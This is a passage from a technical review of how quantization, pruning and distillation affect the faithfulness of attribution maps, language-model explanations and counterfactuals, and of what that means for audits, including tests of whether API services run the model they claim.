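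Wang and colleagues report average declines of up to 4.4% in explanation quality and 3.9% in faithfulness. Their measures of quality include how closely a natural language explanation resembles one written by a person, how many errors another model detects in it, and how fluent a counterfactual is. The direction of change varied even at the same precision. On eSNLI, the resemblance score of Qwen2.5-32B, where values closer to zero are better, improved from −7.68 to −6.61 with 4-bit GPTQ but worsened to −10.50 with 4-bit BitsAndBytes. Accuracy correlated only weakly with the quality of natural language explanations, with coefficients between −0.16 and 0.13 for every model.

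### Two tests of faithfulness

The researchers used two measures to test the faithfulness of natural language explanations. One, the biasing-features test, adds a hint to the prompt, such as a suggested answer. An explanation counts as unfaithful if the hint changes the model's answer and the explanation does not mention the hint. A model that ignores hints therefore passes regardless of what its explanations say. If hints change one answer in ten and the explanations never mention them, the faithfulness rate is still 90%.

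CC-SHAP measures whether the answer and the explanation depend on the same parts of the input. It uses SHAP to score each input token's contribution to the answer and to the text of the explanation, then compares the two sets of scores. The result ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a model labels the review "the plot was dull" as negative and then explains why. The four words contribute (0.1, 0.1, 0, 0.8) to the answer and (0.4, 0.5, 0, 0.1) to the explanation. The cosine similarity is 0.32, which suggests that the explanation depends too little on the word that contributed most to the answer. A high similarity would not prove the explanation right, because the model could rely on "dull" in both cases but write that the word refers to the lighting.

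The table averages the published results over eSNLI, HealthFC and ECQA and over all quantized versions of each model.

| Model | Biasing-features rate, original | Change after quantization, percentage points | Change in CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90% | −0.6 | −0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% | −10.2 | +0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | −0.5 | −0.06 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | −0.7 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3 8B | 66% | −5.7 | −0.05 |
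| Llama 3 70B | 88% | −3.0 | −0.17 |

The biasing-features rate fell by 3.4 points on average, and more than half of that fall came from one quantized model. With 4-bit GPTQ, the rate for Qwen2.5-14B fell from 90% to 42% on eSNLI, from 94% to 49% on HealthFC and from 89% to 31% on ECQA. Without this version, the average fall is 1.6 points across all the models and 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-14B.

That conversion seems to have gone wrong. *Through a Compressed Lens* reports that 4-bit GPTQ cut the same model's accuracy at recalling facts from 73% to 25%. But its accuracy on eSNLI rose from 69.5% to 78.5%, and its CC-SHAP rose from 0.82 to 0.90. Judged only by eSNLI accuracy and CC-SHAP, the model would appear to have improved.

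Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models preserve the faithfulness of their explanations better than smaller ones. The biasing-features results support this for Llama 3, but not for Qwen2.5 when the faulty version is excluded. As measured by CC-SHAP, the largest model in each family lost more faithfulness than the smallest.

Changes in opposite directions also partly cancel in an average. In the biasing-features test, 8.5% of explanations went from faithful to unfaithful after quantization, 4.7% went from unfaithful to faithful, and the remaining 87% kept their status.

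### Asking a model which words mattered

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues prompted the models to list the important words in eSNLI examples. Such a list is a self-explanation because the model generates it, although it resembles a token attribution. They follow a method that checks the list by masking the named words and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

| Model | Faithfulness rate, original | Average change after quantization |
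|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.36 | −0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.57 | −0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.62 | −0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | −0.028 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.44 | −0.041 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.51 | −0.025 |

Every average pass rate fell after quantization, although AWQ left Qwen2.5-7B's rate unchanged and raised Llama 3 70B's by 0.03. The smallest model in each family had the largest drop. But the original models passed only 36% to 62% of the time, so most of the unfaithfulness existed before quantization.

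### The same ratings, summarized in two ways

Wang and colleagues also recruited 48 native English speakers to rate explanations from three of the Qwen2.5 models on eSNLI. The raters scored each explanation from 1 to 5 for trustworthiness (whether people can rely on it) and coherence (whether it is clear and sensible). The table shows the scores averaged over the three models.

| Version | Natural language, trustworthiness | Natural language, coherence | Counterfactual, trustworthiness | Counterfactual, coherence |
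|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.42 | 3.38 | 3.90 | 3.64 |
| GPTQ, 8-bit | 3.15 | 2.83 | 3.21 | 3.05 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 3.20 | 3.32 | 3.16 | 2.80 |
| AWQ | 2.82 | 3.05 | 3.12 | 3.04 |

The paper gives the decline as up to 8.5%. This matches the average fall for natural language explanations, 0.34 points, divided by the four points between the lowest and highest scores. By the same calculation, counterfactuals fell by 17.6%, although the paper describes them as more robust.

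*Through a Compressed Lens* had published the same average ratings a year earlier, so the two papers are not independent evidence. It called the original models' explanations only slightly more trustworthy and coherent than the compressed models', and concluded that automatic measures overestimate the damage. The 2026 paper calls the decline in the ratings considerable and reports a smaller decline on the automatic measures. A later version of *Through a Compressed Lens* omits the explanations and covers only factual recall.

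One of the automatic measures changed between the 2025 and 2026 papers. In the 2025 results for Qwen2.5-7B on eSNLI, 82% of the original model's counterfactuals changed the predicted label, compared with 72% to 77% for the quantized versions. In the 2026 results, the figures were 65% for the original and 65% to 69% for the quantized versions. The fluency scores are identical in both papers, which suggests that the texts were the same and that the change in the test alone turned a decline under quantization into a small improvement.

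Each of 48 people rated 15 explanations, so every combination of model, version and explanation type received about 30 ratings. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the difference between the mean ratings of two combinations has a standard error of about 0.3 points.

The numbers would also fit a design in which two people rated all the explanations from one combination, so a strict pair could lower that combination's score. The raters agreed fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.71 for natural language explanations and 0.64 for counterfactuals), which makes large differences in strictness less likely. But rounding error does not easily explain why the 8-bit GPTQ versions scored lower than the 4-bit ones for the coherence of natural language explanations, since the 8-bit weights are much closer to the originals.

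Three language models rated the same explanations, and none of their scores correlated statistically significantly with the human ratings. The highest correlation was 0.51, and some of those for counterfactuals were negative. With only 12 model versions to compare, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.58 to be significant, so a moderate relationship remains possible. One of the three, DeepSeek-R1, also gave the natural language explanations from 11 of the 12 versions an average of at least 4.7 out of 5 for trustworthiness, which left little room to register a decline.

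### What raters cannot see

A rater judges an explanation from the input, the answer and the explanation. If an original and a compressed model give the same answer and explanation, they must get the same rating, even if only one of them reached the answer in the way described. A high score, even for "trustworthiness", means that the explanation is convincing, and a model that writes well can give convincing reasons that it did not use.

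A low score is just as ambiguous. Suppose a compressed model classifies a review as negative because of its length, and the explanation correctly identifies length as the reason. Raters would probably find the explanation unreasonable and give it a low score, even though it reveals what a user would need to know.

People can test an explanation's accuracy if they have something to check it against. Weber and colleagues mention one such task, counterfactual simulation, in which people use an explanation to predict what the model will do when the input changes. A rater might read that the model classified a review as negative because of the word "dull", then predict how it would classify the review without that word. Comparing the predictions with the model's real answers would show whether the rater had learned anything true about the model from the explanation.

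The experiment would need a control group that predicted the model's answers without seeing explanations, since people can often guess the answers from the text alone. If explanations improved predictions for the original model but not for the compressed one, compression would have made the explanations less informative, even if they still sounded convincing.

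## Methods that keep explanations stable

Ordinary compression does not penalize changes in attribution maps, so several researchers have trained the compressed network to reproduce the original network's maps as well as its predictions. This makes the maps more similar, but it is harder to establish whether the two networks then rely on the same parts of the image. Other work tries to prove that an explanation will remain stable under any change to the weights up to a stated size.

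### Matching maps during compression

Park and colleagues add a penalty during the fine-tuning that follows pruning, or during the training of a distilled student. For each training picture, they calculate it as follows:

1. Run the picture through both networks and take the feature maps $A_c$ of the last convolutional layer.
2. Combine each network's feature maps into a single map by giving each channel $c$ a weight $U_c$ and adding the channels together.
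3. Divide each map by its length, so that only its pattern matters.
4. Measure the distance between the two maps and add it to the training loss.

The full objective is

$$L_{\text{total}}=L+\beta\,d,\qquad d=\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i-t_i)^2}$$

where $L$ is the usual loss, $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the scores of cell $i$ in the compressed and original networks' maps after step 3, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Because step 2 adds up the channels, the method works even when the student has fewer of them than the teacher.

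The formula uses the distance itself, not its square, so the penalty keeps pulling the maps together at nearly full strength until they match. The pull from a squared distance would weaken as the maps converged.

The researchers tested three ways of weighting the channels:

- **Equal weights.** They square the activations and add them up, a technique from earlier work on distillation. The resulting map is the same whichever class they want to explain.
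- **Gradient-based weights.** Each channel's weight is the gradient of the class score, summed over the feature map. After a ReLU, this gives the Grad-CAM map, apart from a constant factor that step 3 removes.
- **Randomly masked weights.** They use the gradient-based weights but drop random channels from the sum. The aim is to stop the student from imitating the teacher's maps only superficially.

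Suppose a picture has a cat on the left and a sofa on the right. One channel responds to the cat, with activations $(2, 0)$, and another responds to the sofa, with activations $(0, 2)$. Giving both channels a weight of 2 produces the map $(4, 4)$, which highlights both objects. If the weights are instead the gradients of the cat score, 1 for the first channel and −0.5 for the second, the weighted sum is $(2, -1)$. The ReLU turns this into $(2, 0)$, which highlights only the cat.

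The table shows the effect of the randomly masked version on Pascal VOC. In each cell, the first figure is for ordinary compression and the second is for compression with the penalty.

| Network | Accuracy (mAP) | Localization AUC | Point accuracy | Cosine similarity to original maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest student | 76.9, 80.9 | 78.7, 88.1 | 67.3, 79.1 | 0.56, 0.84 |
| Unstructured pruning | 87.4, 90.0 | 84.1, 88.5 | 75.4, 79.3 | 0.79, 0.92 |
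| Structured pruning | 83.8, 89.1 | 80.0, 88.3 | 75.3, 81.1 | – |

Localization returned almost to the original network's level (an AUC of 88.8 and a point accuracy of 80.2). The cosine similarity of 0.84 for the smallest student may be a misprint. In the other distillation results, the published distance is close to 100 times one minus the cosine similarity, so this student's distance of 19.49 implies a similarity of about 0.81.

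For the smallest student, equal weights raised the AUC only to 82.0 and the similarity to 0.65, while unmasked gradient-based weights raised them to 87.9 and 0.81. The gradient-based versions have an advantage because the tests also use Grad-CAM. Adding random masking made little difference, so these results do not show whether masking prevents superficial imitation.

The gains in accuracy were much smaller on ImageNet. With 60% of VGG16's weights removed, the penalty raised the localization AUC from 76.0 to 80.9 but accuracy only from 73.31% to 73.32%. The Pascal VOC students had no pretraining and a small training set, so the teacher's maps may have supplied information the students could not learn from so little data.

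### Explanation-enhanced distillation

Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, add a similar term to ordinary distillation:

$$L=L_{KD}+\lambda\big[1-\cos(E_T,E_S)\big]$$

$L_{KD}$ measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's, and $E_T$ and $E_S$ are the teacher's and student's explanation maps for the class the teacher predicts. For standard networks, the maps come from Grad-CAM. The researchers also tested B-cos networks, which have an explanation built into their design.

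In the main experiment, a ResNet-34 teacher with 73.3% accuracy was distilled into a ResNet-18 student, using different amounts of ImageNet data. Agreement is the share of test images that the student and teacher give the same label.

| Training pictures per class | Accuracy, ordinary distillation | Accuracy, with maps | Agreement, ordinary distillation | Agreement, with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
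| 50 | 49.8% | 54.9% | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| 200 | 63.1% | 64.1% | 71.9% | 73.2% |
| All | 71.8% | 71.8% | 81.2% | 81.6% |

The benefit almost disappears with the full data set. This fits the view that the maps mainly make up for a shortage of training data.

Students also inherit the teacher's weaknesses. One B-cos teacher had learned to concentrate its map's score inside human-drawn boxes around objects by highlighting only a small part of each object. When a student learned to match these maps, the share of its score inside the boxes rose from 60% to 71%, but the overlap between the highlighted area and the box fell from 32% to 25%, closer to the teacher's 21%.

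To save computing time, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also calculated the teacher's map once per picture, then cropped and flipped the map along with the picture during training. With 50 pictures per class and a different teacher, this raised accuracy from 33.4% to 38.7%.

### Other training methods

*Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation* (Alharbi, Vu and Thai, 2021) presents XDistillation, which gives the student an autoencoder instead of an extra penalty. This network learns to turn a picture into an approximation of the teacher's SHAP map. The student's classifier receives the autoencoder's output alongside its own features.

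On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures, the student reached 90.9% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for ordinary distillation. However, it also had 27% more parameters, and the experiment did not include an ordinary student of the same size. The researchers measured how often the most important patches had the same sign in the student's and teacher's explanations. Agreement rose from 68% to 71% for SHAP, from 56% to 62% for Grad-CAM and from 50% to 54% for LIME.

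Saliency-guided training aims to make saliency maps cleaner, not to preserve the original network's maps. At each step, it masks the pixels with the smallest gradients and penalizes the network if its output changes. *Quantized and Interpretable Learning Scheme for Deep Neural Networks in Classification Task* (Maleki, Lavaei and colleagues, 2024) combined this with PACT, a form of quantization-aware training that learns the level at which to cut off large activations. Accuracy rose from 99.23% with PACT alone to 99.35% on handwritten digits, and from 75.55% to 76.12% on CIFAR-10. Each gain is only about one standard error for a test set of 10,000 images.

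When Maleki and colleagues masked parts of the digits according to the maps, the guided network lost accuracy faster than the one trained with PACT alone. They do not report a comparison with random masking, so the guided network may have been more sensitive to any masking. They also did not measure how closely the guided network's maps resembled those of a full-precision network.

*Saliency Assisted Quantization for Neural Networks* (Rezabeyk, Beigzad and colleagues, 2024) used the same combination at lower precision. Accuracy on digits fell from 99.5% at full precision to 98.7% at 4 bits and 90.2% at 2 bits, and the maps also looked less clear. Guided training therefore did not prevent the damage from coarse rounding, although the researchers judged the maps mostly by eye.

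*qZACH-ViT* (Angelakis, 2026) applies map matching to 8-bit quantization in small vision transformers trained on seven sets of medical images. Each network averages scores for individual patches to get a class score, so the map of patch scores is part of the prediction and not a post-hoc explanation. One version adds a training penalty for differences between the maps with and without simulated rounding.

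This penalty can conflict with the goal of classifying correctly. Angelakis therefore scales the penalty gradient to the same length as the classification gradient, removes any component that points against the classification gradient, and adds a tenth of what remains to it. For example, if the classification gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the scaled penalty gradient is $(-0.6, 0.8)$, only $(0, 0.8)$ remains. The two gradients conflicted in 46% of training batches.

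The maps from before and after conversion to real 8-bit arithmetic had a cosine similarity of 0.99997 with the penalty and 0.99995 without it, so there was almost no room to improve. The networks had already trained with simulated rounding, so this comparison does not measure how far their maps differ from a full-precision network's.

Cosine similarity is also a weak test for these smooth maps. When Angelakis replaced all the weights with random numbers, the similarity was still 0.963, although the overlap of the top 10% of patches fell to about chance. In the conversion test, that overlap was about 97%, which is better evidence that the conversion preserved the maps.

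### Whether matching maps means using the same evidence

A student could learn to produce the teacher's map while relying on different evidence. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that a retained score should not by default count as evidence that distillation succeeded. A retained map needs similar scrutiny. *Training with Explanations Alone* (2024) states the assumption behind map matching: if explanations adequately represent each input part's contribution, making them match will give each part the same effect in both networks.

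Grad-CAM does not fully meet this condition. Its grid is coarse, so a teacher that recognizes a cat by its ear and a student that recognizes it by a nearby collar could highlight the same cell. In VGG16, each cell's activation also depends on a region up to 196 pixels wide, which is most of a 224-pixel-wide image, so a cell over the cat could respond partly to a sofa behind it.

#### Explainers that were not part of the training

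If a student learned only to match one explainer's maps, its explanations might not improve as much under other explainers. Park and colleagues tested for this in their smallest student, which had learned to match Grad-CAM maps.

| Explainer | Localization AUC, original network | Ordinary student | Student with penalty | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (matched) | 88.8 | 78.7 | 88.1 | 93% |
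| Excitation backpropagation | 84.1 | 76.3 | 82.3 | 77% |
| Relative attributing propagation | 84.5 | 80.9 | 83.5 | 73% |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 85.3 | 79.6 | 82.5 | 50% |

The partial recovery suggests that the penalty affected more than just the Grad-CAM map. However, all these explainers pass a signal back through the last convolutional layer, where the penalty acts, so they are not independent checks. The table also reports localization, and two networks can both highlight the cat while using different features of it.

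Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, deliberately added a misleading cue to pictures of handwritten digits: a grey square in one corner. The square's shade depended on the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures, so a network that relied on it would make errors. They then trained networks with a penalty on any attribution to the square, using one explainer at a time.

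A comparison network was trained without an explanation penalty but with corrected examples in its training data. The last four columns show how much of the square's area each explainer highlighted.

| Training | Test accuracy | Input gradient | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.9% | 23% | 39% | 41% | 60% |
| Penalty on input gradient | 98.8% | 0% | 13% | 0% | 32% |
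| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 12% | 2% | 21% | 33% |
| Corrected examples | 98.9% | 7% | 15% | 19% | 37% |

Friedrich and colleagues conclude that correcting a network through one explainer does not carry over to all the others, and they recommend penalizing several at once. But the network trained on corrected examples had similar scores on the explainers that the penalties did not target. Some of the remaining attribution to the square may therefore come from the explainers rather than from the network's reliance on the square.

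The comparison also shows why the explainer used in the penalty is a poor measure of whether the penalty worked. Grad-CAM highlighted only 2% of the square in the network with the Grad-CAM penalty, compared with 15% in the network with corrected examples. But the network with the penalty was slightly less accurate when the squares were random, so its much lower Grad-CAM score does not mean that it relied on the squares less.

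These penalties discourage the network from using certain regions. HINT, tested in the same experiments, is closer to map matching because it rewards Grad-CAM maps for falling on the right region. On the clothing version of the task, its test accuracy was 58.2%, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training and 89.1% for training without the squares. On digits, it raised accuracy to 96.6%, but Grad-CAM highlighted more of the square than before (47% against 39%), even though the network relied on the square less.

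#### New data and removal tests

Changing the picture tests what a network relies on more directly than comparing explanation maps does. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used training pictures of waterbirds and landbirds in which the background always matched the type of bird. The teacher network had learned to focus on the bird. The researchers then tested student networks on pictures of waterbirds over land and landbirds over water.

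| Student | Accuracy, ordinary distillation | Accuracy, with maps | Agreement, ordinary distillation | Agreement, with maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 20.5% | 32.2% | 55.5% | 64.4% |
| EfficientNet | 27.5% | 37.8% | 59.0% | 68.7% |
| MobileNet | 22.3% | 36.0% | 57.0% | 68.2% |
| ShuffleNet | 23.1% | 37.0% | 57.1% | 68.6% |

Matching the maps made every student less dependent on the background. Of the results here, this one best supports the claim that the method can transfer some of the teacher's evidence to a student. But the transfer was far from complete. There were only two possible labels, so every wrong answer was the label the background suggested, and even the best student gave that label in 62% of cases.

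The teacher also made mistakes. The ConvNeXt student trained with ordinary distillation was right on 20.5% of the pictures but agreed with the teacher on 55.5%, so the two must have given the same wrong answer on at least 35%.

Removal tests give weaker support. In Park and colleagues' test, maps from a student trained with the penalty did almost as well as the original network's. But the test trains a new classifier on the altered pictures, so, as with ordinary students, the result does not show that the student itself used the highlighted pixels.

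In Angelakis's removal tests on the explained network itself, the penalty made little difference. With the gradient adjustment, the area under the deletion curve improved from 0.352 to 0.339, while the area under the insertion curve worsened from 0.375 to 0.364. The network had learned to keep its maps consistent, but the maps did not become clearly more faithful.

### Formal guarantees

Most formal guarantees of stability concern a different kind of explanation, the counterfactual, which describes a change to the input that would alter the output. In the earlier loan example, the counterfactual might be that the applicant would be approved with €5,000 more income, but an updated model could still refuse them at that income.

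A counterfactual is robust if it remains valid after the model changes. Suppose a linear model approves applicants with a positive score $w\cdot x+b$, and the counterfactual $x=(2,3)$ has a score of 0.1. If each weight and $b$ can change by at most 0.01, the score can fall by at most $0.01\times(2+3+1)=0.06$, so the counterfactual will still be approved. If they can change by 0.1, the score can fall by 0.6, so approval is no longer guaranteed.

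In the benchmark *Robust to Which Model Change?* (September 2026), Kostrzewa and Zięba compared six robust methods and two simpler ones on four tabular data sets. They trained five small networks on each data set and made 200 altered versions of each network, 25 for each of eight kinds of change. The changes included small random shifts in the weights, retraining with a new seed or resampled data, and a new architecture.

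Two of the methods provide guarantees for bounded weight changes. RNCE calculates the range of outputs that the allowed changes could produce and accepts a counterfactual only if it stays valid across that range. APΔS instead tests 1,378 random changes. If more than 0.5% of the allowed changes would break the counterfactual, the probability that none of the 1,378 breaks it is less than $0.995^{1378}$, or about 0.1%.

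On the breast cancer data set, 94% of APΔS's counterfactuals remained valid after small random changes to the weights, but only 11% did after retraining with a new seed and 16% after a change of architecture. The table shows the average over all eight kinds of change on the same data. Distance is the average change in a feature, relative to how much that feature typically varies.

| Method | How it finds a counterfactual | Still valid | Distance |
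|---|---|---|---|
| APΔS | Tests random small weight changes | 58.5% | 0.69 |
| Wachter | Searches for a close input, with no protection | 67.8% | 1.16 |
| Nearest neighbour | Uses a similar training example | 94.8% | 1.55 |
| BetaRCE | Tests 32 retrained networks | 97.0% | 1.86 |
| RNCE | Checks all small weight changes | 98.5% | 1.57 |
| RobX, strict setting | Moves towards a region where the output is stable | 100.0% | 2.62 |

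APΔS did worse than the unprotected Wachter method on this data set, although it did better on the other three. Its counterfactuals required the smallest changes to the input, which leaves little margin if the model's decision boundary moves. RobX was the most robust, but its counterfactuals required nearly four times as much change.

These failures do not contradict APΔS's guarantee, because retraining changes the weights by far more than the guarantee covers. The method allowed each weight to change by about 0.0075, a limit estimated from brief updates to the existing network. When Kostrzewa and Zięba estimated the limit from networks trained from new starting weights, it was 0.62 to 0.71. With limits that large, APΔS found no counterfactual for any of the cases they tried.

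Large weight changes do not always change a network's behaviour much. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes many weights but no outputs. A bound on how much each weight can change excludes this harmless swap, yet it may allow a small change that alters a prediction. In the benchmark, small random weight changes altered 0.95% of test predictions on average, while retraining with a new seed altered 4.57%.

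RNCE's counterfactuals remained valid on 98% to 99% of the altered networks on average across the four data sets, including networks changed in ways that its guarantee does not cover. This experimental result applies only to these retraining procedures, and a different procedure could invalidate many of the same counterfactuals.

The same reasoning applies to compression, although the benchmark does not include it. RNCE's guarantee allowed each weight to change by up to 0.005. For weights between −1 and 1, rounding to INT8 changes each one by at most 0.004, so the guarantee would cover it if the activations stayed in floating point. INT4 rounding can change a weight by 0.067, and pruning a weight of 0.1 changes it by 0.1, so the guarantee covers neither. It does not apply at all to distillation into a smaller network.

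## Relying on explanations in an audit

An auditor who cites an attribution map as evidence may be making one or more of these claims:

- The map describes the network that the auditor tested.
- It also describes the network that people use.
- It reveals whether the network relies on a feature that it should not use.

Suppose a network detects arthritis in knee X-rays, and an auditor finds that its saliency maps highlight the joint but not the hospital's tag in the corner. The manufacturer then quantizes the network to INT8 and installs it in a portable scanner. The auditor's maps may be accurate for the original network but not for the quantized one. Even an accurate map of the quantized network may not show whether that network uses the tag.

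### Does the map describe the network tested?

A map describes the tested network only if the explainer responds to what the network has learned, gives much the same map when run again, and highlights parts of the input that affect the output more than other parts do. An auditor who has the network can check these conditions with weight randomization, repeated runs and removal tests, respectively.

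An outsider who sees only decisions and their explanations is in a much weaker position. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) analyse this situation in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*. For example, a group of job applicants might pool the decisions and explanations they received from a company and check whether these are consistent with one another.

In their framework, an explanation for an input $x$ consists of a simple rule $g_x$ and a region $R_x$ around $x$ where the rule should match the model $f$. The rule might be that the model accepts anyone with more than five years' experience, and the region might be applicants with similar qualifications. The explanation's error is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree:

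$$L(x)=\Pr\big[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\big]$$

To estimate this error, the auditor needs the decisions for other people in the same region. If the smallest region contains a fraction $\lambda$ of the population, the number of cases the auditor needs grows roughly as $1/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is one in a million, a sample of 10,000 applicants has a 1% chance of including anyone else from that region.

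Such small regions are realistic when inputs have many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three nested spheres in $d$ dimensions, with a model that labels the middle sphere differently from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule over a ball-shaped region either is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data. With 20 features, that maximum share is less than one case in a billion.

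The general bound is a worst case. For any auditing method, some model and explainer would defeat it, but other explanations may still be possible to check. For example, explanations of simple tabular data can have regions large enough to audit. The framework covers LIME and gradient methods but not SHAP. Passing the audit would not be enough to justify trust, because an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead people in some other way.

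A company could make decisions with a compressed model but compute the explanations from the original, and its customers would probably be unable to tell. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that an auditor needs more access, such as to the model's weights or training data. Developers can also deliberately alter a network's weights to make its explanations misleading.

### Does it describe the network in use?

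The original network's maps describe the compressed network only if compression left them essentially unchanged on the inputs users supply. Even if the two networks make the same predictions, their maps may differ. An auditor also cannot apply a standard correction for compression, because Rabbi and colleagues found that INT8 quantization barely changed one architecture's LIME maps and almost completely changed another's.

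An audit of the original network can therefore miss a problem in the compressed one or report a problem that compression removed. The scanner's network might rely on the hospital tag even though the original did not, or it might no longer rely on something the auditor objected to. Auditing the compressed network itself avoids this, but the auditor has to know which network people are using.

With language models, users often reach the model through an online service (an API) and cannot inspect its weights. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that compares the service's answers with answers from a reference copy of the model. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which is based on a measure $k$ of how similar two texts are:

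$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(a,a')+\mathbb{E}\,k(r,r')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,r)$$

Here $a$ and $a'$ are answers from the service, and $r$ and $r'$ are answers from the reference copy. Suppose the average similarity is 0.62 between two answers from the service, 0.60 between two from the reference copy, and 0.55 between one of each. The result is $0.62+0.60-2\times0.55=0.12$. The auditor then pools the answers, splits them at random into two groups many times, and repeats the calculation for each split. If only 1% of the random splits give 0.12 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation.

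With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against a range of alterations. Gao and colleagues then applied it to commercial services offering four Llama models in summer 2024. Of 31 services, 11 gave answers whose distribution differed from that of the weights Meta had released. Quantization, fine-tuning or a watermark could have caused the difference, and the test does not identify which.

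Quantization can be hard to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied the same test to quantized versions of smaller models. The test's power stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05, its false-alarm rate. Different serving software can also cause false alarms, because it can produce noticeably different answers from the same model.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The auditor generates several answers to the same prompt with a local copy of the model, scores all the answers, including the service's, and records the rank of the service's answer. With nine local answers, each rank from 1 to 10 should be equally common across prompts if the two models are the same. If the service's answers rank first far more often than one time in ten, the models probably differ.

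In tests of this method and two others on 4-bit and 8-bit versions of three models, none reliably detected the 8-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The rank-based test was the most sensitive in three of the other four cases.

The more recent *API-TAIL* (2026) calculates how likely the claimed model would be to give each of the service's answers, then counts the unusually unlikely ones. It first estimates the service's temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. It also calibrates the expected count on a range of legitimate settings and serving software, which should reduce false alarms.

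These studies document differences between the models that services claim to run and the models they actually run, but none describes an audit that failed because of compression. They imply that an auditor cannot assume that a service runs the published weights, or that testing its answers would reveal 8-bit quantization.

A network that runs on the user's device can be easier to identify. If the auditor can obtain the installed file, they can compare its hash, a short fingerprint computed from every byte, with that of the file they tested. Any change to the weights would almost certainly change the hash. A match does not verify the device's software, however, and *API-TAIL* cites controlled experiments in which different software changed a language model's outputs even though the weights were the same. The auditor should therefore run the file on the device itself, or at least with the same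 software.

### Does it reveal a forbidden feature?

A map can reveal that a network uses a forbidden feature only if the input contains the feature, the map highlights it, and someone recognizes what the map shows. To clear a network, an auditor would need to know that the map would have highlighted the feature if the network used it.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting flaws in neural networks. They trained the networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and altered the training pictures for one class by adding a hospital tag or a pattern of stripes, or by blurring the background.

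To confirm that a network had learned to use the added signal, they put the signal into new pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as flawed if this switched its answer to the planted class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time for every signal and class.

They then used the structural similarity index (SSIM) to measure how closely each map resembled an ideal map that highlights only the tag. All the pictures in the table contained the tag.

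| Explainer | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network used it, but they often seemed to highlight it when the network ignored it too. For dogs, the gradient maps of the normal network were slightly closer to the ideal than those of the flawed one. SSIM scores also rise when the blank parts of two maps agree, so they do not measure the tag alone. Even so, an auditor who saw a bright tag on one of these maps could not safely conclude that the network used it.

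The explainers did worse with the blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight. They also gave little help when the auditor had only pictures without the planted signal. On hand X-rays without the tag, the SSIM between the flawed network's maps and the normal network's was 0.35 to 0.39 for every explainer except Guided Backprop, where it was 0.75. Maps with an SSIM below 0.4 look quite different, but retraining alone can also change maps a great deal, and no map can highlight a tag that is not in the picture.

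Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Only some participants knew about the possible spurious signals. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), and the table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, not warned | Flawed network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Flawed network, warned |
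|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

SmoothGrad maps made people less willing to recommend the flawed network, but their median answer was still neutral, even after a warning. People tended to reject the network only if they had been warned and were also shown the importance of named concepts, which could include the planted signal.

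*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations, and proposes a score for comparing all types of explainer on this task. But a person looking at an explanation may miss a spurious correlation even if the explanation contains the information needed to detect it.

### Attributions and the effect of changing a feature

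Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general limit. An auditor often wants to know how the output would respond to a change in one feature, such as the brightness of a tag. The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** The scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the reference inputs.
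- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that some of the reference inputs lie outside the range of changes the auditor cares about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour within that range with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere, which is true of reasonably large ReLU networks.

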